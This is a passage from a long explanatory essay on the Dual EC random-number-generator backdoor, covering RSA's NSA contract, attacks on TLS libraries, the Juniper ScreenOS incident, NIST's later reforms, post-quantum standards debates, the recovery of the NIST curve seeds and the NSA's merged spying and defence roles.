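Dual EC could expose people's messages only if companies built it into their products and switched it on. Two American companies did so: RSA Security, which sold encryption software to other manufacturers, and Juniper Networks, which made firewalls. Journalists later reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security and that the Pentagon had pressured Juniper. In 2012 intruders altered Juniper's version so that they could read its customers' encrypted traffic.

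### The RSA contract

In the 1990s, RSA led the industry's campaign against the Clipper chip, with posters of a sinking ship and the words "Sink Clipper!" Citing two people familiar with the contract, Menn (2013) reported in *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* that the same company had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make Dual EC the default generator in BSAFE, a toolkit that other firms used to add encryption to their products. Programmers often leave default settings alone, so the contract could put Dual EC into products whose makers had never considered it.

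The payment was more than a third of what the responsible division had earned in the previous year. By 2005, according to Reuters, BSAFE and similar tools brought in only $27.5 million of RSA's $310 million in revenue, and many of its top engineers had left. Former employees said nobody raised the alarm because business managers had handled the deal. Several thought government officials had misled the company by presenting the generator as a secure advance.

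RSA (2013) replied within days, "categorically" denying that it had made a secret contract to put a "known flawed random number generator" into BSAFE. It said it had chosen Dual EC as the default in 2004, when the NSA "had a trusted role" in strengthening encryption, and that customers could always pick another generator. It also said it had relied on NIST to judge whether the public warnings of 2007 mattered.

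RSA denied knowingly weakening its products, but it did not deny that the NSA had paid it. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy thought RSA probably had not known of the flaw at first, but asked why it did nothing in 2007. NIST's approval could explain why RSA kept Dual EC as an option, but not why RSA made it the default, because NIST did not recommend a default. In February 2014 RSA's chairman, Art Coviello, explained the choice by saying that most remaining buyers of its encryption tools were federal agencies or their suppliers, and that the default helped to meet government certification rules. But NIST had approved three other generators, which would have met the same rules.

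RSA's reliance on NIST was also a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because NIST had relied on the NSA's advice. An official told Reuters that the NSA had cited the generator's early use inside the government to persuade NIST to approve it.

### Attacking real encryption software

Shumow and Ferguson had tested the attack on the generator alone in 2007. An eavesdropper sees much less of the generator's output in a complete product, so it was unclear whether the attack would work there. In *On the Practical Exploitability of Dual EC in TLS Implementations* (2014), Checkoway, Fredrikson and colleagues tried it on four libraries for TLS, the protocol that protects most secure web traffic: two versions of BSAFE, Microsoft's SChannel and the free library OpenSSL.

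Like Shumow and Ferguson, the researchers replaced the standard's Q with one whose secret number they knew. For BSAFE and SChannel, they had to take apart compiled programs to find the right constants. They then recorded connections and decrypted them from the recordings alone, as a spy tapping a cable would.

At the start of a connection, a TLS server sends 28 random bytes in the open, often with a session identifier of up to 32 bytes. One full block of Dual EC output is 30 bytes. The cost of the attack depends mainly on how much of a block these public numbers reveal. The team measured the longest time each attack could take on a cluster of 16 processors:

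| Library | Dual EC the default? | Useful bytes visible | Longest attack time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSAFE for C and C++ | Yes | 31–60 | About 2 seconds |
| BSAFE for Java | Yes | 28 | 64 minutes |
| SChannel (two methods) | No | 28 or about 30 | 63 or 183 minutes |
| OpenSSL, after repair | No | 32 | 1 second to 83 minutes, or longer |

The C version of BSAFE was the easiest target because it saved leftover bytes for the next request. The generator produced the session identifier and the random number one after the other, so together they always contained a whole block and the beginning of the next. The attacker had to try only 30 starting positions. The Java version revealed just 28 bytes, which left 32 bits to guess instead of 16, about 4 billion possibilities instead of 65,536. Even so, breaking a connection to any of the first three libraries typically cost no more than a dollar in electricity.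 With some types of signature, breaking a single connection also revealed the server's long-term signing key, which the attacker could use to impersonate the server.

Nobody could attack Dual EC in OpenSSL as published, because a faulty self-test shut the generator down as soon as it started. Researchers repaired the fault in case some manufacturer had quietly done the same. The repaired library mixed the time in microseconds, a process number and a counter into the generator's state before each request. An attacker who had already broken one connection to the server knew the process number and the counter, and needed about a second for the attack. Without the process number, the attack took up to 83 minutes, and each unknown bit of the counter doubled that time.

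NIST's suspicious revision of March 2007 restored the attack in some cases where a program mixed in fresh data. None of the team's attacks in the experiments depended on the revision, though the one on OpenSSL came close. SChannel left out the step the revision added, apparently by mistake, which made it slightly easier to attack. If the NSA wanted the revision for eavesdropping, the agency gained little from it in these four libraries.

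The number of people exposed is harder to determine. The team scanned the internet and received usable replies from 21.8 million TLS servers, of which only 720 showed the distinctive mark that BSAFE's Java version leaves by default. About 2.7 million appeared to run SChannel, but they would have used Dual EC only if someone had changed the settings. The scan could not count servers running the C version of BSAFE, which does not normally leave a mark. The experiments prove what the owner of d could have done to these libraries, but provide no evidence that anyone did it.

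### Juniper's two safeguards

Juniper's NetScreen firewalls also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt traffic between sites such as a bank's head office and its branches. In October 2008 the company added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the devices' operating system. When NIST advised against the generator in 2013, Juniper told customers that ScreenOS used it safely. It said that it had generated its own points and that Dual EC only supplied input to an older generator, X9.31, which produced the numbers the device used.

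Either safeguard could have worked. Juniper changed only Q from the standard, but that was enough to make the NSA's secret number useless. Kelsey had believed that nobody ever took this option. But Juniper never explained how it had generated its Q, so someone might have known the secret number behind the new one. The second safeguard would have stopped the known attack even if someone knew that number, because X9.31 would have scrambled the output an attacker needs to see.

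Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reverse-engineered dozens of versions of ScreenOS and found that the second safeguard never ran with the default settings. The main routine was supposed to fill a 32-byte space with output from X9.31, eight bytes at a time, while a counter tracked how many bytes it had filled. Before that, another routine fetched 32 bytes from Dual EC to restart X9.31, stored them temporarily in the same space and left the same counter at 32. When the main routine resumed, the counter showed the space as full, so the routine finished without calling X9.31. The device then used the raw Dual EC bytes left in the space.

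In the previous version, ScreenOS 6.1, the main routine had its own counter, so this error could not occur. The laboratory that tested ScreenOS for government certification did not notice that X9.31 never ran. Several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in the routine also missed it until Willem Pinckaers pointed it out publicly.

ScreenOS 6.2, released in 2008, also lengthened the nonce, a change the attack needed. A nonce is a random number that each VPN device sends the other when they connect, and an eavesdropper can read it. ScreenOS 6.1 sent 20-byte nonces, which would have left an attacker 12 bytes to guess, or 2^96 possibilities, far too many for any computer to try. ScreenOS 6.2 sent 32 bytes, enough for a complete block of Dual EC output plus two bytes for checking the attacker's guess. The researchers knew of no security benefit from nonces longer than 20 bytes. ScreenOS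 6.2 also generated nonces in advance, usually before the secret key for the same connection. Because the attack predicts only later numbers, this order let an eavesdropper decrypt a connection without having seen any other.

To check their analysis, the researchers bought a Juniper device, installed their own Q and decrypted VPN connections in three configurations. The attack would have failed against some other configurations, such as an older type of connection with a strong shared password.

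As far as anyone knows, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, an earlier paper by Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, called the combination a "perfect storm" and found the choice of Dual EC surprising because it took about 125 times as long as X9.31. Some of the changes may have innocent causes. It makes sense to prepare numbers in advance when the generator is slow, and programmers do misuse shared counters. The coincidence is still striking, but outsiders cannot tell sabotage from bad luck without Juniper's internal records.

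### The replacement of Q

In 2012 someone gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced Q. The intruder changed only Q's x-coordinate and the answer that a self-test expected. Juniper unknowingly sent the altered software to customers in August and September. Its output looked as random as before, so no outside test could have revealed the change. From then on, whoever knew the secret number behind the new Q, presumably the intruder, could read the VPN traffic, and anyone who knew the number behind Juniper's original Q no longer could. In October 2013 Juniper assured customers that ScreenOS used its own points, but by then it had been shipping the intruder's Q for over a year.

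Juniper discovered the change in a code review and announced it on 17 December 2015, along with a hidden master password that gave full control of the devices. Its first fix restored the original Q but left Dual EC in place. Juniper did not promise to remove Dual EC until the press had covered the researchers' findings.

### What reporters and Congress learned

Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021) gave the fullest account of who was responsible, though it relied largely on anonymous sources. A former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees said the Department of Defense had made Dual EC a condition of some future contracts. Juniper's engineers knew of the suspected backdoor, and some were worried, but the company wanted to satisfy a large customer. The department declined to discuss its relationship with Juniper.

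APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, was responsible for the new Q, according to two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document that Bloomberg saw. In 2012 Juniper found that hackers had stolen ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. It took this for a theft of trade secrets and did not realize that the hackers had come back and altered the code on the server where it prepared new releases. Bloomberg dated the master password to another break-in in 2014, but Checkoway and colleagues traced it to a version released in April 2013, so at least one of these dates is wrong. China's foreign ministry objected to "arbitrary labeling" without conclusive evidence.

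If the Pentagon did insist on Dual EC, its motive is unclear. Juniper used its own Q, which would have kept the NSA from exploiting the generator unless the agency knew the number behind it. Richard George later said the NSA wanted the generator for government equipment, and Pentagon officials may have wanted it for the same reason. The Pentagon was also a NetScreen customer, so any such demand may have put its own communications at risk.

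Congress learned little more when Senator Ron Wyden, two other senators and 13 members of the House sent Juniper eight questions in June 2020. According to SecurityWeek, Juniper answered that it had added Dual EC at a customer's request, but did not name the customer or say whether it was a government agency. Juniper also said that nobody involved in the decision still worked there. CyberScoop noted that the US government had published no assessment of who was behind the attack or what data they had reached. The FBI had opened an investigation, but according to Menn it was "never publicly resolved".

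The lawmakers then wrote to the NSA. *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*, from Congressman Lynch's office, reproduces their questions, including whether the agency had known of a backdoor when it submitted Dual EC to NIST. They also asked for a "lessons learned" report on Dual EC that senior NSA officials had mentioned to Wyden's staff in 2018. The agency said it could no longer find the report, and Wyden complained that it had refused to answer his questions. The NSA may really have lost the report, but without it Congress could not check what lessons the agency had drawn.

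### "Nobody but us"

The NSA calls a weakness that only it can exploit NOBUS, short for "nobody but us". There is no evidence that anyone stole or calculated the secret number behind NIST's Q or Juniper's. The intruder replaced Juniper's Q and kept the secret number behind the new one, so it made no difference how well anyone guarded the old number.

Anyone who could rewrite Juniper's software could also have added a backdoor that didn't use Dual EC. Checkoway and colleagues argue that this would generally have required much more extensive changes, which somebody might have noticed. The master password weakens their argument a little, because it was an ordinary backdoor and also went undetected for a long time. But logging in with it left a record that a hacker had to know how to delete. An eavesdropper who knew the number behind the new Q could read VPN traffic without touching the device.

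The NSA therefore could not keep the backdoor to itself just by keeping d secret, because it could not secure the servers of every company that adopted its generator.

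## How NIST rebuilt trust in its standards

Only US federal agencies and their suppliers have to follow NIST's encryption standards, so NIST's influence elsewhere depends on whether cryptographers and companies believe the standards are sound. After September 2013, NIST removed Dual EC, changed its rules for dealing with the NSA and hired more cryptographers. It remained the world's main source of encryption standards, partly because of these reforms and partly because no other organization could take over.

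### The removal of Dual EC

On 10 September 2013, five days after the newspapers reported on Bullrun, NIST reopened its standard for public comment. Later that month it issued a bulletin strongly advising against using Dual EC. NIST's *Draft Special Publication 800-90A Revision 1* (2014), published on 21 April, dropped the generator and was open for public comment until 23 May. NIST urged manufacturers to replace Dual EC immediately. It explained that some products listed Dual EC but used another generator by default, and that users might be able to reconfigure the others. NIST asked for comments on a further draft that November. The final version followed on 24 June 2015, according to the timeline in *Dual EC DRBG*.

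NIST warned users within a month, though the formal revision took 21 months. NIST (2015) gave a mild explanation, saying the generator had caused controversy because of "concerns that it might contain a weakness". Cryptographers had known of the weakness since 2007, and the only open question was whether somebody had the secret number.

### The review of 2014

NIST also had to explain how it had approved Dual EC despite the warnings. Kostyuk and Landau conclude that NIST had never expected the NSA to act as an adversary and so had no protection against it. In February 2014 NIST published a draft of NISTIR 7977, its account of how it develops standards. The draft stated that NIST "works closely with the NSA" because the NSA had vast expertise and the law required NIST to consult it.

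Many of the public comments were about NIST's relationship with the NSA. Landau asked what "working closely" meant. The NSA's role had varied. It had supplied the algorithm for NIST's digital signature standard, vetted other people's designs for AES, and promoted its own design, Dual EC. A group of civil society organizations wanted NIST to explain publicly what advice the NSA gave on each future standard and which changes it had requested. The Center for Democracy and Technology asked for written reasons for every feature of a standard, especially its critical parameters, and asked whether NIST trained its staff to recognize attempts at subversion. A rule requiring written reasons would have caught Dual EC, because NIST could not have explained where the point Q came from.

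That spring a panel of outside experts reviewed the process. Its members included Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, Steve Lipner of Microsoft, the Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method. The panel accepted that NIST should consult the NSA but said NIST must be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it. Preneel wanted NIST to define words such as "consult" and "coordination". Rivest went furthest, saying that NIST should rely on the NSA much less and that all their communications about standards should be in writing and on the public record.

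### What changed and what stayed the same

NIST published its revised process in 2016. NIST would accept contributions to a standard only in writing, to keep a record of who had proposed what. If the NSA helped develop a standard, NIST would name the agency as the designer, which it had not done for Dual EC. NIST also promised public access to essential information at every stage and invited cryptographers to report weaknesses in its existing standards.

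The disclosure rule fell short of what Rivest had wanted. The law forbids NIST to name some NSA employees. When someone files a Freedom of Information Act request for documents about the two agencies' joint work, both agencies normally review the documents and can black out passages. Outsiders can now learn that the NSA contributed to a standard, but the NSA still helps decide how much of the agencies' correspondence they see.

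The increase in staff probably mattered more. NIST had four cryptographers when it approved Dual EC and more than three times as many by 2019. It also hosts five or six guest researchers a year, some of them paid by foreign governments. The responsible division's annual budget rose from about $9 million in 2004 to $32 million in 2021. In 2004 Kelsey received an email that practically described the backdoor, but he did not understand its importance. A colleague who specialized in elliptic curves might have helped him understand it, but a rule requiring such emails to be kept on file would not have helped much.

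Congress left in place NIST's duty to consult the NSA, which dates from a 1987 law. In 1989 the two agencies signed an agreement that in practice let the NSA overrule NIST. They replaced it in 2010 with a more equal one, under which the NSA would use NIST's standards where national security allowed. Dual EC remained an approved generator for another three years, so the fairer agreement evidently had not protected NIST. NIST must still consult an agency that once misled it, but this is less dangerous now that NIST has experts who can argue with the NSA's.

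### Why nobody replaced NIST

Kostyuk and Landau asked cryptographers, engineers and officials why they had kept working with NIST. Preneel thought it was "doing a good job" in a difficult situation. Lipner saw Dual EC as something that had happened to NIST rather than something it had caused. Adam Langley, who managed a cryptography library at Google, said that NIST's open competitions had earned it goodwill. A senior cryptographer from Asia gave a more practical reason: "If NIST chooses my algorithm, then my algorithm is used all over the world."

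These interviews are better evidence of how insiders felt than of how everyone else did. Several interviewees worked for NIST or had advised it, and Landau had served on a federal board that advised it on computer security. But Kostyuk and Landau also interviewed Bernstein and his colleague Tanja Lange, two of NIST's most persistent critics. Bernstein had complained in 2014 that NIST issued standards too fast for anyone to examine them properly, and he suspected that it still had a private channel to the NSA.

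Their larger argument is that no other organization had all the necessary money, expertise and official standing. The US government buys equipment that meets NIST's standards, so manufacturers have a reason to adopt those standards, and they sell the same products abroad.

Europe had the best chance of building a rival to NIST. It had excellent cryptographers, two of whom had designed AES, and its governments were angry about American spying. But they treated cryptography as a matter of national security, which the EU's treaties leave to each member state. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began on Crete and spent its early years "fighting for its existence". Several European cryptographers told Kostyuk and Landau that Germany, France and Britain had opposed a joint effort on encryption standards. France and Germany had more expertise than ENISA and did not want to entrust their companies'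 secrets to a weaker agency.

Japan had set up a committee to recommend ciphers in 2000, but few people outside the country used the Japanese designs it recommended. China and Russia had the expertise, but cryptographers elsewhere distrusted their governments even more than the American one. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules, consists of engineers and has no comparable budget. Its sister organization has a cryptography research group, which can adopt a method that experts have already examined. Kenny Paterson, a former co-chair of the group, said it could not run anything as complicated as NIST's search for encryption that resists quantum computers.

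This explains why governments and companies kept using NIST's standards, but it doesn't show whether they trusted NIST again or merely lacked a choice. If they trusted it, we would expect them to have kept its standards even where a good alternative existed.

Elliptic curves offer a partial test of trust in NIST because an alternative to its curves was ready. Bernstein had proposed Curve25519 in 2005 and published fast, working code for it. After the Snowden disclosures, some cryptographers began to doubt NIST's curves too, and Google chose Curve25519 for secure web connections without first consulting NIST or the IETF's sister organization. Microsoft's researchers had designed new curves whose constants left the designer no room for manipulation, but some engineers disliked the proposal because they distrusted Microsoft. Microsoft's product teams eventually followed Google in choosing Curve25519.

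Companies were therefore willing to stop using NIST's curves when they had an alternative. But Curve25519 was also fast and came with working code, so distrust was not their only reason. Many of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity still relied on NIST's curves. This suggests that NIST had kept enough trust to remain acceptable but was no longer the automatic choice it had been before 2013.

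### Simon and Speck

The NSA did much worse at regaining trust. It had designed two ciphers for small devices, Simon and Speck, and asked ISO to make them international standards, but ISO rejected them in 2018. Kostyuk and Landau, citing an account by the cryptographers Tomer Ashur and Atul Luykx, attribute the rejection to the agency's continued refusal to explain the security reasoning behind the designs.

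In 2005 ISO had accepted Dual EC even though the NSA had not explained the origin of a point it supplied for the algorithm. By 2018 the burden of proof had shifted from the agency's critics to the NSA, which could not persuade enough countries that Simon and Speck had no backdoor. The ciphers may well have been sound. If so, the agency's offensive mission had harmed its defensive one, since the NSA could no longer get a good cipher accepted on its reputation.

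The rejection also supports Kostyuk and Landau's view that cryptographers distinguished NIST from the NSA. Cryptographers would take part in a competition that NIST ran, even though the law required NIST to consult the NSA, but they would not accept the NSA's own designs without an explanation.

### The search for post-quantum encryption

A large quantum computer could break the methods that computers now use to agree on secret keys and to sign documents. In 2015 NIST began looking for replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography. That August the NSA advised its partners not to spend much on moving to elliptic curves, because they would soon have to switch again. Outsiders wondered whether the NSA was really worried about quantum computers or had found a weakness in the existing methods.

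NIST received 82 submissions for its post-quantum cryptography standards, from residents of 25 countries on six continents. As with AES, the designers published their methods and tried to break one another's. NIST did not call the process a competition, because its new rules required a competition to have a single winner and it wanted to approve several methods in case one failed. It published the first three standards in August 2024.

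Researchers could take part without trusting NIST. Bernstein submitted designs even though he suspected the organizers, and in 2022 he sued NIST for records of its dealings with the NSA over the project. The number of entries is therefore better evidence that researchers trusted the procedure than that they trusted NIST. Creating a procedure that works even for people who distrust its organizer is arguably a better achievement than restoring trust in NIST itself, since NIST's good intentions had not protected anyone from Dual EC.

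The open competition did not settle how to use the winning methods. The cautious approach is to combine them with older ones. A browser and a website agree on one key with an elliptic curve and another with ML-KEM, NIST's post-quantum standard for this purpose, and mix the two. An attacker then has to break both methods. In the usual combination, the elliptic curve, Curve25519, adds only 32 bytes to ML-KEM's 1,184-byte message.

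In 2025 a working group of the IETF took up a proposal to let secure web connections use ML-KEM alone. Bernstein objected publicly and filed formal complaints, and the dispute continued into 2026. He argued that dropping the older layer would expose users if ML-KEM proved flawed, and accused the NSA of using its influence to weaken encryption again. The NSA had said that it trusted the new algorithms and would not require national security systems to combine them with older ones. Supporters of the proposal replied that ML-KEM alone would be optional, that using two methods requires more code, which creates more room for mistakes, and that the older layer will be useless once large quantum computers exist.

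Bernstein has an interest in the result, since he designed the older half of the usual combination and a rival to ML-KEM. But his technical argument does not depend on his motives or the NSA's. In 2022, researchers in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate that had reached the fourth round of NIST's search, on an ordinary computer. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), from the American company Anthropic, reported that its AI model Claude had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature method. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, NIST was still reviewing HAWK, and the attack halved its effective key strength after 60 hours of work that cost about $100,000. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, reduces an attacker's work from 2^128 steps to 2^64.

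Open review caught both flaws before either method could become a standard. Because this took years and ML-KEM is also fairly new, there is good reason to keep the older layer for now.

The accusation against the NSA is harder to judge. An agency that trusts ML-KEM could honestly prefer the simpler system, and no public evidence shows that it knows of a flaw. But the NSA can influence the market even without a secret flaw, because manufacturers build what large customers will buy, as Juniper apparently did when it added Dual EC to its firewalls. This time the dispute happened largely on public mailing lists, and engineers who disagreed with the NSA could keep using both methods.

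### The origin of the curve seeds

The doubts about NIST's older elliptic curves ended in October 2026. The NSA had generated these curves in the late 1990s, and NIST published them in 2000. Each has an equation of the form y² = x³ − 3x + b. To obtain b, the NSA ran a 20-byte number, called the seed, through a scrambling function. Anyone could check b by repeating that step, but Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) noted that the NSA had supplied the seeds "with no explanation or justification".

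Critics feared that the NSA secretly knew of a class of weak curves. The agency could have tried one seed after another until a weak curve came up, though it could not have worked back from a weak curve to a seed, because the scrambling function cannot practically be reversed. If one curve in a trillion were weak, the search would take about a trillion attempts. The mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes replied that a class large enough to find this way was unlikely to have gone unnoticed by everyone else for so long.

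In September 2014, Bernstein asked Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had produced the seeds, where they came from (Cook, 2026, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*). Solinas answered that he had scrambled a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but could not remember the exact words. He had already tried every similar phrase he could think of. He died in early 2023. In October 2023, a cryptography engineer offered $12,288 for the original phrases, tripled if the winner gave it to charity (Valsorda, *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*).

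Three years later, an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke, Faridi (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*. Claude found the answer in under half an hour. The NSA's program had generated the seeds from the computer's clock, not from a phrase. It used the time to start drand48, an ordinary random-number function, then took 20 bytes at a time and tested whether they gave a usable curve. For P-256, the most widely used of the curves, the clock read 01:52:34 (Greenwich time) on 16 August 1997, and the program took the 1,842nd candidate. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the result with his own program and paid the prize, which Anthropic's team gave to charity.

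The program should have accepted about twice as many seeds as the NSA published, and the gap is still unexplained. On the P-256 run, for instance, the 876th candidate also gave a usable curve. Valsorda considered several explanations, including a bug, and found none that fitted well. Even so, the gap leaves little room for manipulation. If the NSA could pick any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and any of the first 16 usable curves after it, it had about a billion possibilities, or 2^30. In 2017 Bernstein and Lange described a way to plant a weak curve that needed about 2^70 attempts, a trillion times as many, so the new result rules that method out. Only a very common weakness could have turned up in a billion attempts, and other researchers would almost certainly have found it by now.

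### Why the result does not clear Dual EC

Dual EC normally runs on P-256, one of the curves that the result cleared, but its backdoor works even on a strong curve because it depends on the secret number that links the points P and Q. A strong curve helps whoever holds that number, because it stops everyone else from calculating it. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, had already warned readers not to confuse the seeds with Dual EC's constants.

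To clear Dual EC in the same way, someone would have to show that Q also came from a clock or a phrase through a process that left nobody with a secret number. Johnson's 2004 email to Kelsey suggests that Q did not come from such a process.

### The price of an unexplained constant

The NSA could have prevented the suspicion about its curves by publishing the program and five dates. Perhaps nobody at the agency thought of it in 1997, when few people doubted the seeds. After 2013, the missing explanation led standards bodies to consider replacing sound curves and Microsoft's researchers to design new ones that hardly anyone used. As late as March 2026, *trusting the curve*, an article by the blockchain company Chia, still treated the unexplained seed of P-256 as a reason for concern. Valsorda thought such speculation had damaged confidence in good encryption, especially among non-specialists,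 although most practitioners had never been seriously worried.

Some of the effort was still useful because Curve25519 gave engineers a fast alternative. The suspicion turned out to be wrong, but it was reasonable after Dual EC. After one proven or probable deception, every unexplained number from the same source looks more suspicious, and the honest employees who produced those numbers cannot easily defend themselves.

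Solinas tried to answer and apparently told the truth as he remembered it, but he misremembered, and people went searching for a joke that had never existed. Even an honest account was a poor substitute for a record that others could check. Solinas had been dead for three years when Claude found the answer. Valsorda now recommends NIST's curves over Curve25519, "just in time for them to be retired" in favour of post-quantum signatures.

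## Separating spying from defence, and the handling of software flaws

NIST regained some trust, partly by hiring experts who could challenge the NSA's. The NSA was still responsible for both spying and defence, and in December 2013 President Obama's review group proposed moving the defensive mission to a separate agency. Obama rejected the proposal, and in 2016 the NSA merged its spying and defensive branches. The government adopted a policy of reporting most of the software flaws it finds instead of keeping them for spying. This has led to some valuable disclosures, but the public cannot see which flaws the agencies keep secret.

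### What the review group proposed

Clarke and colleagues thought the NSA had acquired its jobs through historical accident, and that nobody designing it from scratch would have given one agency all of them. Its director also led US Cyber Command, a military unit created in 2009 to fight in computer networks. The reviewers wanted the NSA to gather foreign intelligence and leave almost everything else to others.

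The reviewers proposed making the Information Assurance Directorate, the NSA's defensive branch, a separate agency within the Department of Defense that would no longer report to intelligence officials. They would have preferred to move it to the Department of Homeland Security, but expected Congress to object to taking it out of the defence budget. They wanted Cyber Command to have its own head, since military doctrine does not normally put intelligence officers in charge of combat. They also urged Obama to consider a civilian as the NSA's next director.

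Moving the defenders out of the NSA would not stop it from weakening the products they were trying to protect. The group therefore recommended that the government support encryption standards and not "in any way subvert, undermine, weaken, or make vulnerable" commercial software. It also said the government should make sure that zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's maker, are fixed quickly. In rare cases, senior officials from all the departments concerned could let an agency briefly use such a flaw to collect important intelligence.

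The reviewers were surprisingly reassuring about the past, saying they knew of no vulnerability created by the government in widely available software that let criminals or foreign governments decrypt people's data. That statement doesn't cover a backdoor that only the NSA can open. By then, Juniper's firewalls had also been running an intruder's version of Dual EC for more than a year, but nobody had discovered it yet. The reviewers added that the NSA had "made clear" it did not engineer weaknesses into the encryption used in global commerce, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's own budget request.

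### What Obama accepted

On 13 December 2013, five days before publishing the report, the White House announced that one military officer would continue to lead both the NSA and Cyber Command. A spokeswoman called this the most effective way to accomplish both missions, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *NSA, cyberwatch to stay unsplit; review submitted* (2013). Truthdig's *Obama Backs NSA, Fails to Demand End to Bulk Data Collection* noted that Obama did not address the undermining of encryption standards in his speech on surveillance the following month.

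| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| Move information assurance out of the NSA | Refused; the NSA merged it with signals intelligence in 2016 |
| Appoint separate heads for the NSA and Cyber Command | Refused; one person still led both in November 2025 |
| Require Senate confirmation of the NSA's director | Adopted by Congress in 2014 |
| Stop undermining encryption standards | Not addressed in Obama's January 2014 speech |
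| Use zero-days only rarely and briefly | Partly accepted, with a broad exception |

By September 2016, top administration officials had come to support separating Cyber Command from the NSA, according to Grischkan (2016). But Congress then prohibited the split until the Pentagon's leaders certified that it would not put Cyber Command's effectiveness at unacceptable risk. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, still thought the joint leadership served national security well. It also warned that making Cyber Command responsible for training its own forces would overwhelm its leaders, partly because they already ran the NSA.

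### The merger of 2016

In February 2016 Admiral Michael Rogers, the NSA's director, announced a two-year reorganization called NSA21. The NSA (2016) promised that both its core missions would "remain unchanged", but it replaced the old structure with six new directorates. It merged the operational staff of signals intelligence and information assurance into a single Directorate of Operations, and moved most of the remaining defensive work, along with its technology branch, to a Capabilities Directorate.

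This was nearly the opposite of what the review group had recommended. Peter Swire, one of its members, said he hoped the agency would explain how it planned to keep rebuilding trust with private companies (Volz, 2016, *Security Agency merging offensive, defensive hacking operations*).

The defenders were the smaller group in the merger, though the exact ratio is not publicly known. emptywheel's *NSA Reorganizing in Manner that Directly Conflicts with President’s Review Group Recommendation* (2016) quoted a *Washington Post* report that they numbered about 3,000 and that signals intelligence had eight times as many people. In CyberScoop's *NSA seeks to reassure on merging cyber defense, offense*, the intelligence historian Matthew Aid put the ratio at two to one. He expected the defenders to keep doing the same work, but thought the mission was "being demoted".

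### For and against one agency

Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, defended the merger by arguing that attackers and defenders now work on "only one global network". Someone who has broken into a particular kind of server knows which traces an intruder leaves and which faults to repair first. Richard George, who had defended the NSA's conduct over Dual EC, told CyberScoop that technical staff on the two sides had always shared their methods. Inglis added that the merger would make signals intelligence managers responsible for the success of defence too.

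The staff of Curtis Dukes, the last head of the Information Assurance Directorate, had helped with every major hacking incident the government faced over the previous two years, including the theft of files from its personnel office. They had also spent almost two years helping Microsoft counter "pass the hash", a technique in which an intruder logs in with a stolen, scrambled copy of a password without learning the password itself. These examples are good evidence that defenders inside the NSA can do valuable work, but they are not evidence for the merger, because they all date from when the defenders had their own directorate.

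The review group wanted the two sides to keep sharing knowledge after a separation, so the disagreement is over who decides when one side wants to fix a flaw and the other wants to exploit it. If both sides have the same boss, the agency settles the dispute internally and outsiders see only the result. George acknowledged that he also had to overcome outsiders' suspicion of the agency throughout his career.

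An independent defensive agency might never hear of the software flaws that the NSA's hackers find. The hackers are more likely to mention them to defenders who work alongside them. Separation would have made outsiders more willing to trust the defenders, but it could have left the defenders knowing about fewer flaws. To work well, it would have needed a rule requiring the spies to report the flaws they found.

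### New public faces for defence

In October 2019 the NSA opened a Cybersecurity Directorate, which it presented as a way of uniting foreign intelligence with defence. The directorate kept the two missions together but gave defence its own leader again, and it began to publish warnings and technical advice under the NSA's name. Its first head was Anne Neuberger, whom the agency had made its first chief risk officer soon after the Snowden leaks. She recalled in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026) how far the agency's view of itself had differed from the technology industry's. She had concluded that officials should ask whether a programme is wise as well as whether it is lawful.

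Britain had gone further in October 2016, when it set up the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The centre combined GCHQ's information-security branch with other government teams that dealt with cyberattacks. It has its own chief executive and a London headquarters, away from GCHQ's main base in Cheltenham, and it openly advises businesses and households. It is still part of GCHQ, so its staff can use secret intelligence about hackers.

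The disadvantage became clear in November 2018. Ian Levy, the NCSC's technical director, and a senior GCHQ code-breaker proposed that messaging companies could secretly add a government listener to an encrypted conversation. Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp were among the signers of an open letter against the idea. Levy had at least argued for it in public, which nobody did for Bullrun. But companies that had gone to the NCSC for help protecting their users now saw its technical director arguing for a way to listen to those users.

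### After Heartbleed

In April 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL that let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, sometimes including passwords and keys. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for two years, but the government denied this. The denial was apparently the first time the NSA had said whether it knew of a particular flaw, according to Sanger's *Obama lets NSA exploit internet flaws*. Officials also told Sanger that Obama had decided in January that the agency should normally reveal major flaws, except where there was "a clear national security or law enforcement need".

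Later that month, Michael Daniel, the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, explained the policy in *Heartbleed* (Daniel, 2014). He listed nine questions he would ask when an agency wanted to keep a flaw secret, including how widely people used the vulnerable system, how much damage an enemy could do, and whether anyone would notice. He would also ask how badly the government needed the intelligence, whether it could get it another way, and whether an agency could use the flaw briefly and then report it.

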